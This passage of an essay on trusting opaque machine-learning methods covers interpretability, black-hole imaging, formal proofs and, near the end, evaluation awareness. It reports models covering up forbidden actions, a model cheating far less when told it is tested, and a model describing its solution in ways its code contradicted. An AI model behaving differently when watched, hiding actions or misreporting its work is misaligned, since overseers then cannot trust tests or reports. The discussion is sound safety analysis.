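Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team's main focus had been a long-term programme "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the previous year, the team had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

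Lindsey argues that other work is more urgent than fully understanding a model, and doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible. People can often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing any. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why.

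The Jacobian lens, one of the newer tools, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly, and the lens averages many such tables into one for each layer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts the model's activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. This version picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Applied to the Dallas prompt, a lens like this might show "Texas" in a middle layer, but it would leave out how the model got there and what it did next.

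Other researchers, including ARC's, still aim for more than a summary. The work on single parameters continues the attempt to read sparse models completely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls its approach "a very ambitious bet" and says that complete reverse engineering has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI still argues for continuing, on the grounds that an explanation at the most detailed level needs fewer assumptions and could justify more confidence.

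How far people can rely on a summary depends on whether they want to find a problem or rule one out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a tool that never raises false alarms would detect such a goal 30% of the time. If the tool finds a hidden goal, the model certainly has one. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7%. With a tool that detects 95% of such goals, it would fall to about 0.6%.

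The detection rates are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues made the same point about their graphs in 2025, when they wrote that failing to find problems would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. Partial tools are therefore much better suited to investigating why a model misbehaved, which Anthropic now emphasises, than to showing that a model which has behaved well so far contains nothing dangerous.

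## Whether reliability can be shown without looking inside

People who can't read a whole network, and don't trust a summary of it, can still test what it does. Computational reliabilists hold that evidence from such tests can be enough to show that the network is reliable. This kind of evidence is unusually hard to get for astronomers who make images of black holes, because nobody can compare the image with the black hole itself.

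### Making an image from sparse data

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, by the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder, examines the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a group of radio telescopes around the world that together have about the resolution of a dish the size of the Earth. In 2019 the EHT published the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87. In 2022 it published an image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

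Each pair of telescopes samples the source at one point, so eight telescopes provide only 28 samples at a time. The samples are also noisy, and many different images fit them. In a simplified example, astronomers know that the brightness values of four pixels in a row add up to 10 and that the first two add up to 6. The values 3, 3, 2, 2 fit, but so do 6, 0, 0, 4. An algorithm designed to produce smooth images would output 3, 3, 2, 2, which is wrong if the source is two bright points.

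The EHT ran several imaging algorithms with many settings and compared the results to avoid mistaking such an assumption for a discovery. Most of the images showed a ring, but its bright spots moved depending on the algorithm and settings, so the EHT doesn't trust them.

The EHT has not yet used machine learning for its official images, but doing so could save a lot of time. The EHT observes for about a week a year, and it took until 2024 to publish the M87 image from its 2018 data. A planned expansion would observe for about three months a year at first and later all year round.

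Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers may rely on a method they can't see into, under these conditions:

- **Varied training data.** The examples cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- **Bias tracking.** Researchers study how their own choices might push the results in one direction.
- **Benchmarking.** They first test the method where other methods have already produced results.
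- **Robustness.** The method's results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three conditions are enough for watching the same black holes at a familiar resolution. For new kinds of observation, such as much sharper images, the method also has to agree with independent methods. If the relevant conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand that anyone explain the network.

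Their example is a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, which were used to train a Google system called AutoML. It then found 2,487 more possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Nobody had to know how AutoML recognises a trail. But the scientists left almost a third of its finds unconfirmed, so the final list's reliability comes much more from their checking than from AutoML's accuracy.

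Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they don't share their mistakes. Suppose each of three imaging methods draws a ring that isn't there in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will do so together in one case in 1,000. If they all rely on the same false assumption, all three could do so in one case in ten. Doboszewski and Elder accept agreement between several machine-learning methods, provided someone can show that the methods are independent. This may be difficult without looking inside, because two networks with different training data can still have picked up the same accidental clue. Comparison with an older algorithm is safer because people wrote down its assumptions.

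### Simulations that scientists couldn't diagnose

The most troubling opacity Doboszewski and Elder found was in the simulations astronomers use to infer what is happening around a black hole, not in neural networks. Astronomers compare their observations with these simulations, which model hot, magnetised plasma in strong gravity. For Sagittarius A*, the EHT tested its simulations against 11 observational constraints, such as the source's size and how much its brightness varies.

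None of the standard models met all 11 constraints, though two met the nine that did not concern variability. Six models with less common assumptions met all 11 at first, but each failed at least one in longer runs. The EHT could not tell whether the failures came from incomplete physics in the models, a constraint that was wrong or wrongly applied, or the numerical methods.

Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because scientists can't determine which features account for their successes and failures. This fits Beisbart's view that opacity is a lack of understanding, since the scientists chose the equations and still couldn't diagnose the problem. Doboszewski and Elder worry less about M87, where a clear class of models reproduces the observations. But scientists can know that a model matches the data without knowing which of its features produced the match, so the M87 simulations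 may be nearly as opaque, even though their success makes the opacity less of a practical problem.

A machine-learning method trained on such simulations will reproduce their errors. One such method, PRIMO, learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots which fine details tend to accompany which broader structures, and used this to make the M87 image about twice as sharp. PRIMO isn't a neural network, and people don't usually consider its method opaque, but the detail it added could still be wrong if real black holes differ from the simulated ones.

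There is some evidence that PRIMO does more than reproduce its training data. It could still reconstruct black-hole images when trained on random blobs, although it needed more components. But PRIMO's training data was based on an assumed black-hole mass that came partly from the EHT's 2019 image, so agreement between PRIMO's image and the EHT's isn't fully independent evidence.

### A proof that anyone can check

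Mathematicians can have a much better outside check than astronomers. Duede and Davey say that if an opaque model outputs only the claim that a theorem is true, its track record gives people at most inductive grounds for believing the theorem. If the model also stores a proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can check every inference.

A recent example is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model disproved in papers dated December 4, 2026. According to the conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matching with the rule y = x³. The rule matches each number with exactly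 one number and is continuous in both directions, but its reverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so the matching isn't smooth.

Two copies of the number line have a smooth matching, because one can pair each number with itself. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space for which every possible smooth matching fails. One can do this without trying them all by finding a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces with a smooth matching, and showing that this quantity differs. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and permitted axioms.

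*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 327,902 lines in the 1,931 Lean files downloaded from OpenAI's release. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take 38 days without sleep, but the statement of the theorem takes only a few lines and closely follows one in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics. People still have to check that this statement and the definitions behind it mean what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

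The papers also contain another argument for the same result, but it has no Lean proof yet. It uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is delighted by this but jokes that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense!" Both arguments came from an OpenAI model, and mathematicians know no more about how it found one than the other, but they can rely on the formal proof at once because it is written in Lean.

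Formal proofs are a special case because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. But a chemotherapy dose of 40 milligrams looks the same whether it came from a sound calculation or a lucky guess, so someone has to check it by finding out what happens to the patient.

Some answers fall in between. Duede and Davey describe a language model that wrote programs to build large "cap sets". In their example, each point is a row of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and no three points in the set may add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The model found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. For any two points, only one third point would break the rule, so a full check means looking up that point for each of the 130,816 pairs. Duede and Davey say a mathematician can easily check the result. That seems optimistic for someone without a computer, but a short program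 can do it. The check doesn't show that 512 is the maximum.

Duede and Davey leave open how far similar checkers could help in the rest of science. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but outside mathematics people often disagree about the premises.

### When the test doesn't match the use

Sometimes there is nothing to compare an answer with. PRIMO's developers acknowledge that, below a certain size, nobody can infer structures from the EHT's data, with or without machine learning. Any detail smaller than that must come from the method's assumptions. Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying even on the detail PRIMO adds beyond the array's own resolution, since no independent method can confirm it yet.

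In other cases a method passes its tests and then fails under different conditions. Doboszewski and Elder mention cosmologists who trained networks on about a million galaxies from simulated universes. A network could estimate how much matter a universe contained to within about 10% from just one of its galaxies. But networks trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa, although tests within one family would have made them look very reliable.

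An outside test revealed this failure but didn't explain it. The networks may have relied on some peculiarity of the simulation software. If so, researchers who knew what it was could check whether real galaxies share it. Without that knowledge, they have to test the networks on more simulations and hope that one resembles the real universe.

Someone may also change the conditions deliberately to make the system fail. Ratti points out that altering a few pixels, too slightly for people to notice, can lower a network's performance. A good score on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence of how the network will perform on images chosen by an attacker.

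### Models that recognise a test

Outside testing also assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. For a program that classifies photographs of moles, this depends mostly on whether the test photographs are typical. A language model working as an agent gets much more information about its situation, some of which may indicate that it is being tested.

This has become a practical problem with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. Before release, Anthropic audited the model in many test conversations. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation, and a judge scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the internal readouts connected this treatment with a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,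 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the model's safety. But cheema complains that the company's report gives almost no indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changes. The 43% could include both conversations in which the model only mentioned that it might be in a test and ones in which it avoided something it would otherwise have done.

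A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. These figures come from one task and a couple of days' work, so they may not hold elsewhere.

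Suppose, though, that a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and cheats on only 7% of those, but cheats on 34% of real tasks and of the tests it doesn't recognise. Testers would measure a rate of 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%, about a third of the true figure. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate of 12.4% more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 34%.

Most of the reliability indicators that Durán and Formanek proposed suffer from this.

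| Indicator | Effect of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Scores may describe only how the model behaves in tests |
| Robustness analysis | Varying a test doesn't help if the model recognises every version |
| History of use | Records of real use suffer least, but leave out failures that nobody noticed |
| Expert knowledge | Experts may be judging untypical behaviour |

Experts can also misjudge what they see. When a grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice read them and at first thought the grader was wrong. The model's description of its solution looked honest, but the numbers in its code differed from those in the description.

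Outside experiments can measure part of the problem, as the one with the extra line did. But while researchers can easily tell a model that it is being tested, it is much harder to convince it that it isn't. Looking inside could help, because the readouts can pick up signs of test awareness that don't appear in the model's output. Researchers can also suppress the relevant features and rerun the task. If the cheating rate then rose from 7% to 34%, they would know that the original test had understated it.

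Such an experiment needs a control, because suppressing any features might make a model behave worse. Researchers could suppress unrelated features by the same amount and compare the results. They would also have to make sure the tool had found the right features, because a tool that missed some would make the tests look better than they are.

A reliabilist can accept all this, since Durán and Jongsma were willing to count transparency as an additional indicator of reliability. But they presented it as optional, and transparency is much harder to do without when a model can recognise a test. Evidence from outside the model is still enough for AutoML's asteroid trails, because the scientists could check each find themselves.

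### Knowing that an answer is right and understanding why

Even a perfect test shows only that an answer is correct. Scientists usually also want to understand why it is correct, and it is less clear that they can do this with a network they don't understand.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, rather than by the model's opacity. Doboszewski and Elder apply this to the asteroid search, where the link comes from astronomers' existing knowledge of what kind of trail an asteroid leaves in an image. Wu and Zhang's network for detecting criminals from their faces has no such link, and explaining its parameters would not provide one.

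Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), is more sceptical. He asks whether a scientist who learns from a network that there will be a thunderstorm thereby understands why. To understand why, she would need an explanation, which Beisbart treats as an argument that contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The explanation would have to be roughly correct, and she would have to accept it for good reasons and be able to use it to reason about similar cases.

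His example is a set of weather networks from 2021. Researchers built them with almost no knowledge of meteorology, and their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Later networks have done better than conventional models. Beisbart writes out a network's forecast as an argument, roughly like this:

1. The temperature, pressure and so on have these values now.
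2. Later values depend on the present ones in the way the network calculates.
3. So the weather will have those values later.

A good record of forecasts is a reason to believe the second premise, but that premise is little more than the claim that the network predicts the weather correctly. A conventional simulation relies instead on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and apply to many things besides weather. The network may contain something equivalent, but a scientist who only trains and runs it can't tell whether it does.

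Researchers have sometimes found a law inside a network. In a 2023 study that Beisbart discusses, researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and designed it to represent forces between pairs of bodies.

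Beisbart also considers a scientist who has run a network so often that she can guess what it will predict. She has learned how some features of the weather go together, but she still has no explanation. He says that if she answers questions about other cases by running the network again, any understanding belongs to her and the computer together.

Beisbart accepts that networks can help scientists understand things in other ways. One of his examples is a random forest that modelled the Earth's surface temperature. Researchers ran it with and without human influences on the climate, and it reproduced the observed warming only when those influences were included. If the model is accurate, this indicates that people caused at least part of the warming. The researchers reached this conclusion without looking inside the model, but it depends on evidence that the model matches the real climate,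 as Sullivan would expect.

Sullivan is therefore right that opacity doesn't rule out learning about causes. But evidence linking a model to the world isn't enough for the kind of understanding Beisbart has in mind. Meteorologists know that present temperature and pressure affect tomorrow's weather, so they have good evidence of this kind for a weather network. The network can still give them a correct forecast they can't explain, unless they find out what it has learned or already have an explanation from elsewhere.

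OpenAI's disproof is better in this respect because a formal proof consists of reasons that people can study even if they know nothing about the model that wrote it. Specialists can also understand the overall plan, which is to find a quantity that distinguishes the new space from the ordinary sphere, without reading hundreds of thousands of lines. But studying a proof takes time, and proofs now arrive quickly. In October 2026, a headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* read "Deluge of 377 OpenAI proofs bewilders the math world".

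Morrison has started a public project to write the missing Lean proof of the other argument. The project's blueprint sets out what has to be proved. Morrison invites people to have their AI systems fill in the items, and asks mathematicians who know the subject to correct the blueprint.
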